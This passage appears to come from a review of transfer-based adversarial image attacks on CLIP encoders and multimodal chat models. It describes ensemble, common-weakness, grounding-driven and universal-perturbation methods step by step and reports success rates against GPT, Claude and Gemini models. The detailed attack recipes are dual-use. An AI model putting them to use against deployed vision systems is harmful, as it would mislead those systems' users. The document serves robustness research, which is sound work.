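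Momentum had no consistent effect. Removing it from M-Attack-V2 lowered the attack's success rate by 12 points on Luna and raised it by 2 points on Astra. Both papers also compared plain sign steps with momentum on older victim models.

| Attack | Victim | Sign steps only | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4o | 95% | 93% |
| M-Attack | Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 91% |
| M-Attack | Claude 3.5 | 29% | 20% |
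| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-4o | 98% | 96% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 87% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Claude 3.7 | 46% | 57% |

M-Attack-V2 also needs more computation than M-Attack. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a step with ten crops and two extra targets takes about 17 times as much as an M-Attack step with the same surrogates. They measured 24 seconds per image for M-Attack-V2 with only two crops, compared with 22 for M-Attack and 546 for SSA-CWA. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack after 500, but with ten crops those 100 steps would still take more than three times as much computation as M-Attack's 500.

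In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to stabilise M-Attack in another way. Their attack first matches a coarse version of the target, reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarged again, then a 112-pixel version, and finally the full 224-pixel image. The coarse versions lack fine detail, so early steps can't overfit to the surrogates' responses to it. The attack also matches features from the surrogates' intermediate layers. It selects layers whose gradients, averaged over the image's patches, point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the ensemble's final embeddings.

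### Concentrating the perturbation on the subject

M-Attack tends to concentrate its changes in the middle of the image. *Grounding-Driven Attack*, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, instead concentrates them on the parts of the image that its caption describes. This attack is untargeted and uses a single surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14.

GPT-4o first writes a one-sentence caption. A method called Grad-ECLIP then scores each image patch by how much it contributes to the similarity between the image and the caption on the surrogate. The attack uses these scores to give each pixel its own budget:

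$$\epsilon_i = r\,\epsilon + (1-r)\,\epsilon\,\frac{M_i}{\bar{M}}$$

*M_i* is the score at pixel *i*, *M̄* is the average score and *r* is the share of the budget that the attack spreads evenly across pixels. With ε = 8/255 and *r* = 0.2, a pixel with a score of zero may change by up to 1.6/255, and a pixel with twice the average score by up to 14.4/255. The attack then takes 100 PGD steps to push the image away from its caption and its original features, with an extra loss on the patches that match each noun phrase.

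The researchers chose these regions to work around differences between models' attention maps. The top 20% of patches by Grad-ECLIP score overlapped somewhat more with the patches important to LLaVA, an open chat model, than CLIP ViT-L/14's own most important patches did. The overlap was 0.223 for the Grad-ECLIP patches and 0.112, about chance level, for CLIP's own. Hiding the high-scoring patches also removed more of the key words from LLaVA-style captions than hiding random patches did.

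The next table compares the attack with VT-Attack, usually the strongest earlier method in the study. An attack succeeded if a judge model labeled the victim model's new caption as no longer fitting the original photo.

| Victim | Image encoder | VT-Attack | Grounding-driven | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0 |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% | 9.4 points |
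| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | 38.6% | 11.0 points |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% | 41.2% | 9.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own ViT | 31.4% | 39.0% | 7.6 points |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2% | 33.2% | 5.0 points |

Both attacks did better against victims with the same type of encoder as the surrogate, but the gain from grounding did not depend in any simple way on how similar the encoders were. It was about the same for LLaVA as for InternVL3. Excluding OpenFlamingo, where there was no room to improve, it was smallest for Kimi-VL. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA gave very different results despite their similar encoders, so the rest of a chat model clearly matters too. On CIFAR-10 classification, the average gain over eight victims was only about three points.

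The difference between the surrogate and the victim mattered more when Zhang and colleagues kept LLaVA as the victim and changed the surrogate. The grounding-driven attack succeeded 55.4% of the time with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, 36.6% with CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2. Its lead over the best earlier attack shrank in the same order, from 9.4 points to 8.2, 5.8 and 0.4. Choosing where to put the perturbation seems to help little if the surrogate's features are too unlike the victim's.

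Part of the gain also comes from the uneven budget. The 8/255 limit applies only to the average change per pixel, so the most important pixels can change by more than the earlier attacks allowed. With a uniform limit of 8/255, the new attack's success rate fell to 48.8% on LLaVA, 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% on InternVL3. It then beat VT-Attack by 2.8 points on LLaVA and 3.8 on InternVL3, but trailed it by 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-VL.

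Against closed models, diverse inputs and extra surrogates helped much more than grounding. The basic attack succeeded 16.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and doubling the budget raised these rates to 20% at most. Adding diverse inputs and two more CLIP surrogates, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, raised the rates to 80.0% and 66.8%. VT-Attack reached 64.3% and 58.5% with the same additions. Because the experiment added both at once, it doesn't show how much of the increase came from diverse inputs.

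### Comparisons with the same surrogates

Some gains persist when competing attacks use the same surrogate and budget. *Transform to Transfer* compares six retrieval attacks on Flickr30K at 8/255 with ten steps. DRA and LSSA came after SGA, the set-level guidance method.

| Attack | CLIP ViT to ResNet | CLIP ResNet to ViT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.03% | 5.40% |
| Co-Attack | 29.50% | 27.24% |
| SGA | 53.26% | 39.02% |
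| DRA | 64.88% | 48.47% |
| LSSA | 78.54% | 65.28% |
| *Transform to Transfer* | 95.15% | 80.74% |

The last four attacks all succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on their own surrogates, so the differences between them come from transfer rather than white-box strength. They also replace one word of each caption, which inflates all four rates. SGA's 53.26% is the same figure in *VEAttack* that looked too high beside studies with a budget of 2/255. The larger budget probably explains that discrepancy.

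For chat models, Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with the surrogate models from MPCAttack, a rival method that combines several kinds of vision model. These surrogates are three CLIP models, DINOv2 and a small chat model, InternVL3-1B.

| Victim | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2, same surrogates | M-Attack-V2, its own four CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 62% | 61% |
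| GPT-6 Luna | 49% | 81% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 98% | 97% |

With the same surrogates, M-Attack-V2 outperformed MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models. Switching M-Attack-V2 from its own surrogates to MPCAttack's added between one and 14 points. The attack method therefore mattered more than the surrogates on these models. On Claude, both attacks succeeded too often for the comparison to be informative.

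For other victim models, the choice of surrogates matters more than any of these refinements. Zhao and colleagues also ran M-Attack-V2 with different pairs of surrogates.

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP ViT-B/32 models | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Two CLIP ViT-B/16 models | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP models with 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
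| Two DINOv2 models | 91% | 5% | 81% |

The pair that worked best on Claude was the worst on the other two victim models. The effect of a surrogate also depended on the victim in M-Attack, where dropping ViT-B/32 cut success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, but on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which makes universal perturbations, found CLIP a better surrogate than SigLIP or ImageBind, a Meta model that links images to sound and other inputs. The earlier attacks in its comparison failed even with CLIP, so a good surrogate is not enough by itself.

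## Attacking several surrogate models at once

An ensemble attack looks for one perturbation that works on every surrogate, in the hope that the victim shares the weaknesses it exploits. M-Attack and most of its successors use three or four surrogates at once, and other researchers have used as many as 64.

### The ensemble objective

The simplest ensemble attack maximises the mean loss over *T* surrogates:

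$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} J_i(x+\delta)$$

Here *J_i* is the loss on the *i*-th surrogate, and δ has the same budget as before. Because the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, the attacker computes one gradient per surrogate, averages them and uses the average in the usual PGD step. In the earlier four-value example, this averaging cancelled each surrogate's own errors.

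For CLIP, *J_i* is usually a cosine similarity that each surrogate computes in its own embedding space. Huang and colleagues average these losses because they can't average the embeddings, which have different numbers of dimensions in different models. Attacks on ordinary classifiers sometimes average the models' class scores or probabilities instead, as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes, but this requires all the surrogates to use the same list of labels.

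### When the gradients cancel

In their study of scaling laws, Liu and colleagues found that with plain averaging, the size of the averaged gradient shrinks as models are added. They ran ten steps of a momentum attack on ensembles of one to 30 image classifiers, and they describe the attack as eventually stalling completely. They call this problem gradient conflict, and conjecture that the gradients of ordinary models point in more or less random directions and so cancel each other out.

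Geometry could explain this. If *T* gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their mean is 1/√*T* as long as each one, or 18% as long with 30 models. As *T* grows, the mean also aligns less with each surrogate's gradient, so each surrogate's loss rises more slowly. The mean's shorter length doesn't shorten the attack's steps, because the attack uses only the sign of each component.

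The attacker cares about the victim, though, and here averaging can still help. Suppose the cosine between any two models' gradients is *c*, and the victim is no different from the surrogates in this respect. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the victim's gradient is then

$$\frac{c\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{1+(T-1)\,c}}$$

which rises with *T*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, measured an average cosine of about 0.006 between ImageNet classifiers. The table shows what the formula gives for that value.

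| Surrogates | Cosine with each surrogate's gradient | Cosine with an unseen model's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.025 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.041 |

So an ensemble attack can progress more slowly on its surrogates but faster on the victim. These cosines are very small, but the first-order account tends to underestimate transfer.

Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that gradient conflict is less serious than it sounds. They ran a plain averaged momentum attack on eight victim models, untargeted, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps. The average success rate was 72.6% with four surrogates and 93.2% with 20. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the momentum attack they tested became more successful with more surrogates, though it improved more slowly than the alternatives. Gradient conflict may matter more for targeted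 attacks, which Liu and colleagues mainly studied, because these must bring every surrogate to the same wrong answer.

### The common-weakness method

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the remedy that Liu and colleagues adopted. Each surrogate has its own best adversarial image *p_i* near the current image *x*, where the attacker's loss peaks. Moving away from the peak costs the attacker roughly

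$$J_i(p_i) - J_i(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^{\top} H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

where *H_i* describes how sharply the loss curves around the peak. If curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models, the average cost is at most half the average curvature times the average squared distance. An attacker should therefore look for an image where the peaks are broad and the different models' peaks lie close together. Chen and colleagues call such a point a common weakness, and their method the common weakness attack, or CWA. One round goes as follows:

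1. Take a small step in the wrong direction, one that lowers the mean loss.
2. From there, take a small step along the first surrogate's gradient. Compute the second surrogate's gradient at the new position and step along that, and so on through all the surrogates. Scale each gradient to the same length.
3. Subtract the image at the start of the round from the image at the end, and add the difference to a running total, as in ordinary momentum.
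4. Return to the start of the round and move each colour value by α according to the sign of the total, staying within the budget.

The first step favours broad peaks, because the gradients in step 2 come from a slightly worse image nearby. The second step deals with gradient conflict. Suppose there are two surrogates with gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂ and the inner steps have size β. Averaged over the two possible orders, and leaving out the scaling, the total movement in step 2 is about

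$$\beta\,(g_1+g_2) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

The first term is the same as in plain averaging. The second moves the image towards places where the two gradients agree more. With the scaling, the method increases the cosine similarity of the gradients rather than their dot product.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 31 victims with six surrogates: four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models, one of them a transformer. Against a ViT-B/16 classifier, taking the surrogates in turn beat the averaged momentum attack by nearly 30 percentage points. They argue that averaging weakens the influence of the one surrogate that resembles the victim. CWA takes about twice as much computation per step as the momentum attack, but it still did better when they gave it only five steps.

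*Devling into Adversarial Transferability* lists other remedies, including one that reduces the variance between the surrogates' gradients and another that keeps adjusting the surrogates' weights. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) attributes the weak transfer between convolutional networks and ViTs mainly to large differences between their gradients. Its method handles gradients from the regions the models attend to separately from the rest, and beat two recent ensemble attacks by 15.0 and 9.6 points on ImageNet. All of these tests used ordinary classifiers, so it is unclear how much the methods would help with a mix of CLIP backbones.

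### A scaling law for surrogates

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how far transfer improves as an attacker adds surrogates. They start from their theorem on independently drawn surrogates, which also gives the speed of convergence. Let *x\** be the image that does best on average over a whole population of models, and let *x̂* be the best image for *T* models drawn independently from that population. If *x̂* approaches *x\** as *T* grows, then

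$$\sqrt{T}\,(\hat{x} - x^*) \;\to\; \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

where the right-hand side is a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance Σ. The distance between the two images therefore shrinks like 1/√*T*, and the difference in average loss like 1/*T*. Four times as many surrogates would halve the distance and cut the difference in loss to a quarter.

This is the same mathematics that describes how a statistical estimate improves with more data, with surrogates in place of data points. The theorem's assumptions fit real attacks poorly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not independent draws, because all are public models trained on ImageNet. They treat the theorem as a sign that the attack converges, but not as directly relevant to their measurements. The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at the best image, which may not hold when the budget stops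 colour values from changing further.

The theorem's estimate is also far too large. For cross-entropy, it puts the difference in loss at about *D*/(2*T*), where *D* is the number of colour values and *T* is the number of surrogates. With 224 by 224 pixel images and 64 surrogates, that is nearly 1,200, while the losses in the experiments normally lay between 0 and 10. Bringing the estimate below 1 would take more than 75,000 surrogates. The theorem gives a reason to expect that more surrogates help, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

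The estimate comes from the experiments. Liu and colleagues collected 64 image classifiers from many design families, including ResNets, VGGs, EfficientNets and ViTs. They drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and attacked seven classifiers with other designs, such as Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The attacks were targeted at five classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), used 100 photos and had a budget of 8/255. Each ran for 40 steps of SSA-CWA, which adds spectrum simulation to the common-weakness method. The success rate followed

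$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Every doubling of the ensemble thus added about the same number of percentage points. The slope α was the same for victims with the same architecture, while *C* also depended on the target class and the attack's settings. Small ensembles gave erratic results because the results depended heavily on which models were included.

The law is a fit to seven ensemble sizes, with a mean squared error between 0.0023 and 0.0040, or a typical miss of five or six percentage points. The law must eventually break down, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see the trend, because larger budgets soon brought the rate close to 100%.

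The success rate also depended on the attack algorithm. Removing spectrum simulation from CWA lowered it by 6 to 26 points across three victims and two target classes. The surrogates and victims were all trained on ImageNet, so the law describes transfer between models that share training data and may not hold for victims trained on other data.

### Twelve CLIP surrogates

Liu and colleagues then replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP models and pulled each photo's embedding towards that of a picture of the target. The surrogates were OpenAI's ViT-L/14, Google's SigLIP-SO400M, three DataComp models and seven LAION-2B models (six ViTs, from B/32 to bigG/14, and a ConvNeXt-L).

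The victims were multimodal chat models from 2024. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, success rates again rose with the number of surrogates. The table gives the results on GPT-4o with all 12 surrogates.

| Target | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% |
| Car | 22% | 52% |

These results are for a 2024 model, and the scoring was lenient. An attack succeeded if a GPT judge found any mention of the target in GPT-4o's description of the image, so a description of the original scene with a faint cat in it would count. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter measure, under which an attack failed if the description mentioned noise, poor quality or signs of editing. At 8/255, success rates were about ten points lower under the stricter measure.

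Success depended more on the target than on the victim model. Liu and colleagues also tested eight other chat models, and the car was the hardest target for each of them at both budgets. At 16/255, success rates across all nine models ranged from 42% to 55% for the car and from 88% to 99% for the cat. An average over targets therefore depends heavily on which targets the experimenter chooses.

The figures also differ greatly from those in the M-Attack study, where SSA-CWA succeeded against GPT-4o only 9% of the time at 16/255. That study used fewer surrogates, arbitrary pictures as targets instead of five familiar classes, and a score based on how well two captions matched. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from the extra surrogates.

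### More surrogates or a better attack

Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on larger ensembles rather than on intricate algorithms for a few surrogates. Later results on chat models only partly support this.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) introduces O-Attack, which averages over several altered views of the image at each step and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates. With three CLIP surrogates, its average success rate on recent chat models was 81.4%. Removing one or two of them lowered the rate to between 60.0% and 74.9%. Even with one surrogate, O-Attack beat an earlier method, FOA-Attack, which reached 46.2% with three. A version of O-Attack that uses less computation, with three surrogates and only three views, reached 71.7%, slightly more than MPCAttack's 69.7% with six surrogates.

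Randomly switching off parts of a model also creates extra surrogates with little extra compute, since each version responds a little differently. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability* found that attacks relying on this alone usually do worse than those using separately trained models, because the versions are too similar. O-Attack combined it with three separate surrogate models, and its success rate fell to between 72.7% and 75.8% when the schedule for how much to switch off was changed.

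The choice of surrogates also matters. Zhao and colleagues chose the four CLIP surrogates for M-Attack-V2 partly for their different patch sizes, because perturbations transfer poorly between ViTs whose patch sizes differ. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) reports that PRAFAttack, the attack that begins with a coarse version of the target, did better with five encoders than with three. The five were three CLIP models, DINOv2 and the image encoder of InternVL3-1B, so the larger ensemble also included encoders trained in other ways.

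The same paper used three surrogates to train a network called SPARK, which produces starting perturbations. Used without retraining, SPARK raised the five-encoder attack's success on three leading chat models by 4 to 6 points, so part of what it had learned was not specific to its own surrogates.

### X-Transfer

X-Transfer, by Huang and colleagues, is the largest test of CLIP ensembles. It makes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds unchanged to every image. This is harder than tailoring a perturbation to each image, so its success rates are not comparable with those of the per-image attacks.

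Computing gradients on dozens of encoders at every step would be slow. X-Transfer uses only *k* of the *N* encoders in its pool at a time and treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machines to keep playing. A "machine" here is an encoder, and it pays out more the less the current perturbation fools it. Each step goes as follows:

1. Give every encoder in the pool the score below, and pick the *k* with the highest scores.
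2. Add the current perturbation to a batch of 1,024 images.
3. For each chosen encoder, compute the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images. This is its reward.
4. Update the encoder's running average reward *R_i* and the number of times it has been chosen, *n_i*.
5. Move each colour value of the perturbation by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average similarity over the chosen encoders, and keep the total within 12/255.

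$$\mathrm{score}_i = R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here *n* is the total number of choices so far. The first term favours encoders that are still hard to fool, and the second favours encoders that the attack has rarely chosen. After 1,000 choices, for example, the second term is 0.53 for an encoder chosen 50 times and 0.37 for one chosen 100 times. The encoder chosen 100 times then scores higher only if its average similarity is at least 0.15 higher.

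Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine CLIP encoders that were not in any pool. The table gives relative ASR, the share of an encoder's clean accuracy that the attack removed, averaged over the nine.

| Pool (*N*) | Used per step (*k*) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72.7% | 31.2% | 26.3% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 52.1% | 69.2% |
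| 32 | 8 | 86.9% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 16 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 75.6% |

The average rose by about five points per doubling up to 16 encoders, then by 4.4 and 2.0 points over the next two doublings, which is slower than a logarithmic law would predict. This is partly because some datasets had little room left for further gains. A universal perturbation tends to push most images towards one label. For example, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified 87.6% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images as ships. Even if it labelled every image a ship, it would be right about the tenth that do show ships, so pushing images towards one label cannot raise relative ASR much above 89%. But the gains also shrank on ImageNet, which was not near such a limit.

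The same perturbations also affected chat models, and using more surrogates again made them more effective. On MSCOCO photos, the relative drop in caption quality for LLaVA rose from 9.4% with one surrogate to 29.6% with the pool of 64. For BLIP-2, it rose from 18.9% to 64.1%. MiniGPT-4's caption quality dropped only 28.6%, though it has the same type of image encoder as BLIP-2.

### Choice of surrogates and cost

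The pool of encoders seems to matter far more to X-Transfer's success than the bandit rule for choosing among them. With the pool of 16, choosing encoders at random gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the bandit rule, so random choice achieved almost 90% of the improvement over a single surrogate. Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the random result significantly poorer and credit the reward with much of the method's success.

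Yang and colleagues found much the same with per-image attacks on ImageNet classifiers. When they drew four surrogates at random from 20 at each step, the success rate was 88.4%, against 72.6% for a fixed set of four and 93.2% for all 20 at every step. In a smaller test on four defended classifiers, enlarging the pool from three surrogates to four, while still using three per step, raised success from 30.8% to 35.1%. Using all four at every step added only 0.1 points. A likely reason is that the perturbation builds up over many steps, so it averages over all the models the attack has used, even if each step uses only a few.

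Using only some of the encoders at each step reduces the compute needed for a large pool. With a pool of 16 encoders, X-Transfer took 8.0 GPU-days when it used all of them at each step, 2.3 when it used four and 0.3 when it used one. Even with one encoder per step, it did about as well as with all 16.

A large pool doesn't help every attack, however. Huang and colleagues also ran their selection method with the loss from ETU, an earlier universal attack on CLIP that uses local as well as global image features. ETU's average relative ASR was 49.8% alone and 48.2% with the pool of 16. The simple cosine loss gained more than 20 points from the same pool.

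ResNet surrogates did poorly against ViT victims, while ViT surrogates transferred to ResNets. The retrieval attacks showed the same pattern, but the ResNets' weakness as surrogates could come from their training data as easily as from their backbone. The ResNets in the pool of 16 were trained on CC12M or YFCC15M, which have roughly 12 and 15 million image–text pairs, while the ViTs were trained on hundreds of millions or more.

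Two earlier universal attacks in the same study give a better comparison because their surrogates were OpenAI models trained on the same data. C-PGC averaged 24.3% with a ResNet-101 surrogate and 51.6% with a ViT-B/16. ETU averaged 25.2% with a ResNet and 49.8% with the ViT-B/16. Seven of the nine victims were ViTs, which favours a ViT surrogate, but a twofold difference on matched data is good evidence that the backbone matters.

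Adversarial images made with convolutional surrogates can still fool ViTs if there are enough surrogates. Yang and colleagues used up to 20, all convolutional, and their attack's success rate against a ViT-base classifier rose from 54.7% with four surrogates to 85.5% with 20. However, these were per-image attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and all the models were trained on ImageNet.

### Shared data in the X-Transfer pools

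Huang and colleagues describe their test as strictly black-box because none of the nine victim models was in a surrogate pool. The test was black-box with respect to the victims' weights, but the victims and surrogates often shared training data, as the table shows.

| Victim | Training data | Same data in pool of 16? | Pool of 32? | Pool of 64? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five OpenAI models | WebImageText | no | no | no |
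| EVA-CLIP E/14 | LAION-2B | yes | yes | yes |
| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | yes | yes | yes |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | no | yes | yes |
| MetaCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | MetaCLIP | no | no | yes |

The pool also contained models even more similar to some victims. At its largest, it included a "plus" version of the EVA-CLIP victim, also trained on LAION-2B, and models one size smaller and one size larger than the victim trained with CLIPA, a method for training CLIP with less compute. As the pool grew from 16 to 64 models, it therefore included models trained on the same data as more of the victims. Some of the improvement may come from this overlap instead of from the number of surrogates.

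The number of surrogates is also somewhat inflated. The pools of 32 and 64 models include checkpoints from epochs 31 and 32 of the same LAION-400M training runs, and these checkpoints are probably almost identical. The theorem's assumption of independent draws is even less accurate here than in the experiment with ImageNet classifiers.

Training data affects what the perturbations look like, though appearance is only indirect evidence about transfer. Most of X-Transfer's patterns resembled buildings mixed with fragments of text. When Huang and colleagues used four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on satellite photos, the patterns looked like satellite photos instead, whether they optimised the perturbation on ImageNet or on satellite images.

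OpenAI's five models are the best test of whether transfer requires the same data, since no surrogate was trained on OpenAI's dataset. Huang and colleagues show the results for individual encoders only as charts, but a lower limit for these five can be calculated from the averages. Even if the largest pool's perturbation had removed all the accuracy of the other four victims, the OpenAI models must have lost at least 56% of theirs on average for the overall average to reach 75.6%. On ImageNet alone, the same calculation gives at least 34%. So the attack did transfer to models trained on a different dataset, although OpenAI's models had been used to filter some of the surrogates' data.

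## The role of shared training data, objective and architecture

Two CLIP models can share training data, training objective, architecture, or any combination of these. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 share data and objective but not architecture. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and LAION's share architecture and objective, and their data overlap to an unknown extent. A ViT-B/32 trained to predict ImageNet labels shares only its architecture with those two ViT-B/32 models. Measuring what one factor contributes to transfer requires changing it while holding the other two fixed, which few published comparisons do.

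### Objective: CLIP surrogates and label-trained surrogates

Developers often build other systems on top of CLIP's image encoder, including ones that outline the objects in a picture (segmentation), draw boxes around them (detection), write captions or answer questions. Hu, Gu and colleagues (*As Firm As Their Foundations*, 2024) attacked more than 20 such systems using only an openly available CLIP encoder as the surrogate.

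Their attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), works on the encoder's internal features. At each layer, a ViT holds one vector for every image patch, plus an extra one, the class token, that summarises the whole image. PRM turns all of these vectors away from their original directions by minimising

$$L = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} \cos\big(f_l^{\,p}(x+\delta),\, f_l^{\,p}(x)\big)$$

where *f_l^p* is the vector for patch *p* at layer *l*. A ViT-B/16 has 12 layers and divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, so the sum has 2,364 terms, compared with one in the usual untargeted embedding loss. In a ConvNeXt, the vector at each position in the feature grid takes the place of a patch.

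Covering every patch matters for segmentation, which needs information about each region. On the segmentation system CAT-Seg, the full attack cut the score from 46.2 to 4.2, while an attack on the class tokens alone cut it to 22.2.

Hu and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 250 steps with random resizing. Their surrogates were a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-L, both CLIP models trained on LAION data. The table shows selected results. Higher scores mean the victim model performed better, and the scales differ between tasks.

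| Victim and task | Victim's CLIP backbone | Clean | ViT-B/16 surrogate | ConvNeXt-L surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, segmentation | ViT-B | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| ZSSeg, segmentation | ViT-B | 46.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| FC-CLIP, segmentation | ResNet-50×64 | 55.2 | 22.7 | 8.2 |
| CORA, detection of familiar classes | ResNet-50 | 36.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| CapDec, captions | ResNet-50×4 | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
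| LLaVA, captions | ViT-L/14 | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, questions | ViT-L/14 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

The images made on the ViT-B/16 reduced SAN's performance slightly more than an attack that used SAN's own gradients, which left its score at 7.1. Question answering suffered least. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because question-answering systems can often guess an answer from the wording of the question.

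Some of these victims contain an encoder that is identical or nearly identical to the surrogate. FC-CLIP, for example, keeps its CLIP encoder frozen, so using the ConvNeXt-L attack on its ConvNeXt-L version is close to a white-box attack. That attack cut the score from 57.0 to 0.9. Results where the backbones differ are better evidence of transfer, and scores still dropped by a large amount in those cases.

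Hu and colleagues tested what CLIP's training contributed by repeating the attack with surrogates that had the same two architectures but were trained to classify ImageNet photos. The table gives segmentation scores for four of the seven victim models. The last column gives the share of the clean score that the attack removed, averaged over all seven.

| Surrogate | CAT-Seg, ViT-B | CAT-Seg, ViT-L | SED, ConvNeXt-L | FC-CLIP, ResNet-50×64 | Average share removed |
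|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 60.5 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4.2 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 30.9 | 64% |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 24.4 | 36.9 | 35.5 | 49.6 | 32% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-L | 23.3 | 32.1 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 78% |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 35.7 | 42.8 | 29.3 | 31.9 | 41% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-L, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 21.3 | 28.7 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 79% |

Adversarial images did roughly half as much damage when the surrogate was an ImageNet classifier instead of a CLIP model. The CLIP model was trained on captioned web images and the classifier on labelled photos, so they differ in both data and objective, and either could explain the result.

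The victims were also all built on CLIP, so the CLIP surrogates had more in common with them. The MF-CLIP study used ordinary classifiers as victims and found the reverse ranking, with an ImageNet ResNet-50 being a better surrogate than CLIP's ResNet-50. Together, the two results suggest that CLIP is a good surrogate mainly for models that resemble it.

In the last row, CLIP was as good a surrogate after further training on ImageNet labels as it was before. So the shared weaknesses seem to come from pretraining, and later training on different data with a different objective doesn't easily remove them.

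Li, Wang and colleagues ran the cleanest test so far of how the objective affects transfer. They kept the images and the backbone fixed and found poor transfer between models with different objectives. But none of their models learned from captions. Comparing a CLIP model and a SigLIP model trained on the same image-caption pairs would show how much the loss matters among models that do.

### Data: a study that doesn't measure transfer, and one that does

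*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It examined four ViT-L/14 CLIP models trained on different data more closely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the attacks flipped.

| Training data | Average | Hue shift | Heaviest circle mask | Severest corruptions |
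|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, 400M pairs | 27.1 | 16.1 | 83.0 | 51.6 |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5B pairs | 24.3 | 14.5 | 77.3 | 45.5 |
| DFN-2B | 24.0 | 10.8 | 87.7 | 41.6 |
| LAION-2B subset and COYO-700M (EVA-CLIP) | 18.5 | 11.5 | 69.8 | 29.6 |

Zimmerli and colleagues call these black-box attacks, accurately, since the attacker knows nothing about the victim model. But the attacks use no surrogate or gradients, so they do not measure transfer. They were random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, common corruptions such as blur and fog, and artistic renditions of the same classes. The size of the changes had no limit like ε. A model that performs badly on masked images does not necessarily respond to small pixel changes the way a surrogate does.

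The study also compares datasets unevenly, because EVA-CLIP, which did best, has a modified transformer design and starts from pretrained weights. The two MetaCLIP models allow a fairer comparison, in which the larger dataset lowered the average by only 2.8 points. The ranking depends on the distortion, since DFN-2B gave the best resistance to hue shifts and the worst to heavy masks.

Across all 36 models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. But larger models tend to be trained on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to about half a point per tenfold increase, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered the rate by 12.5 points.

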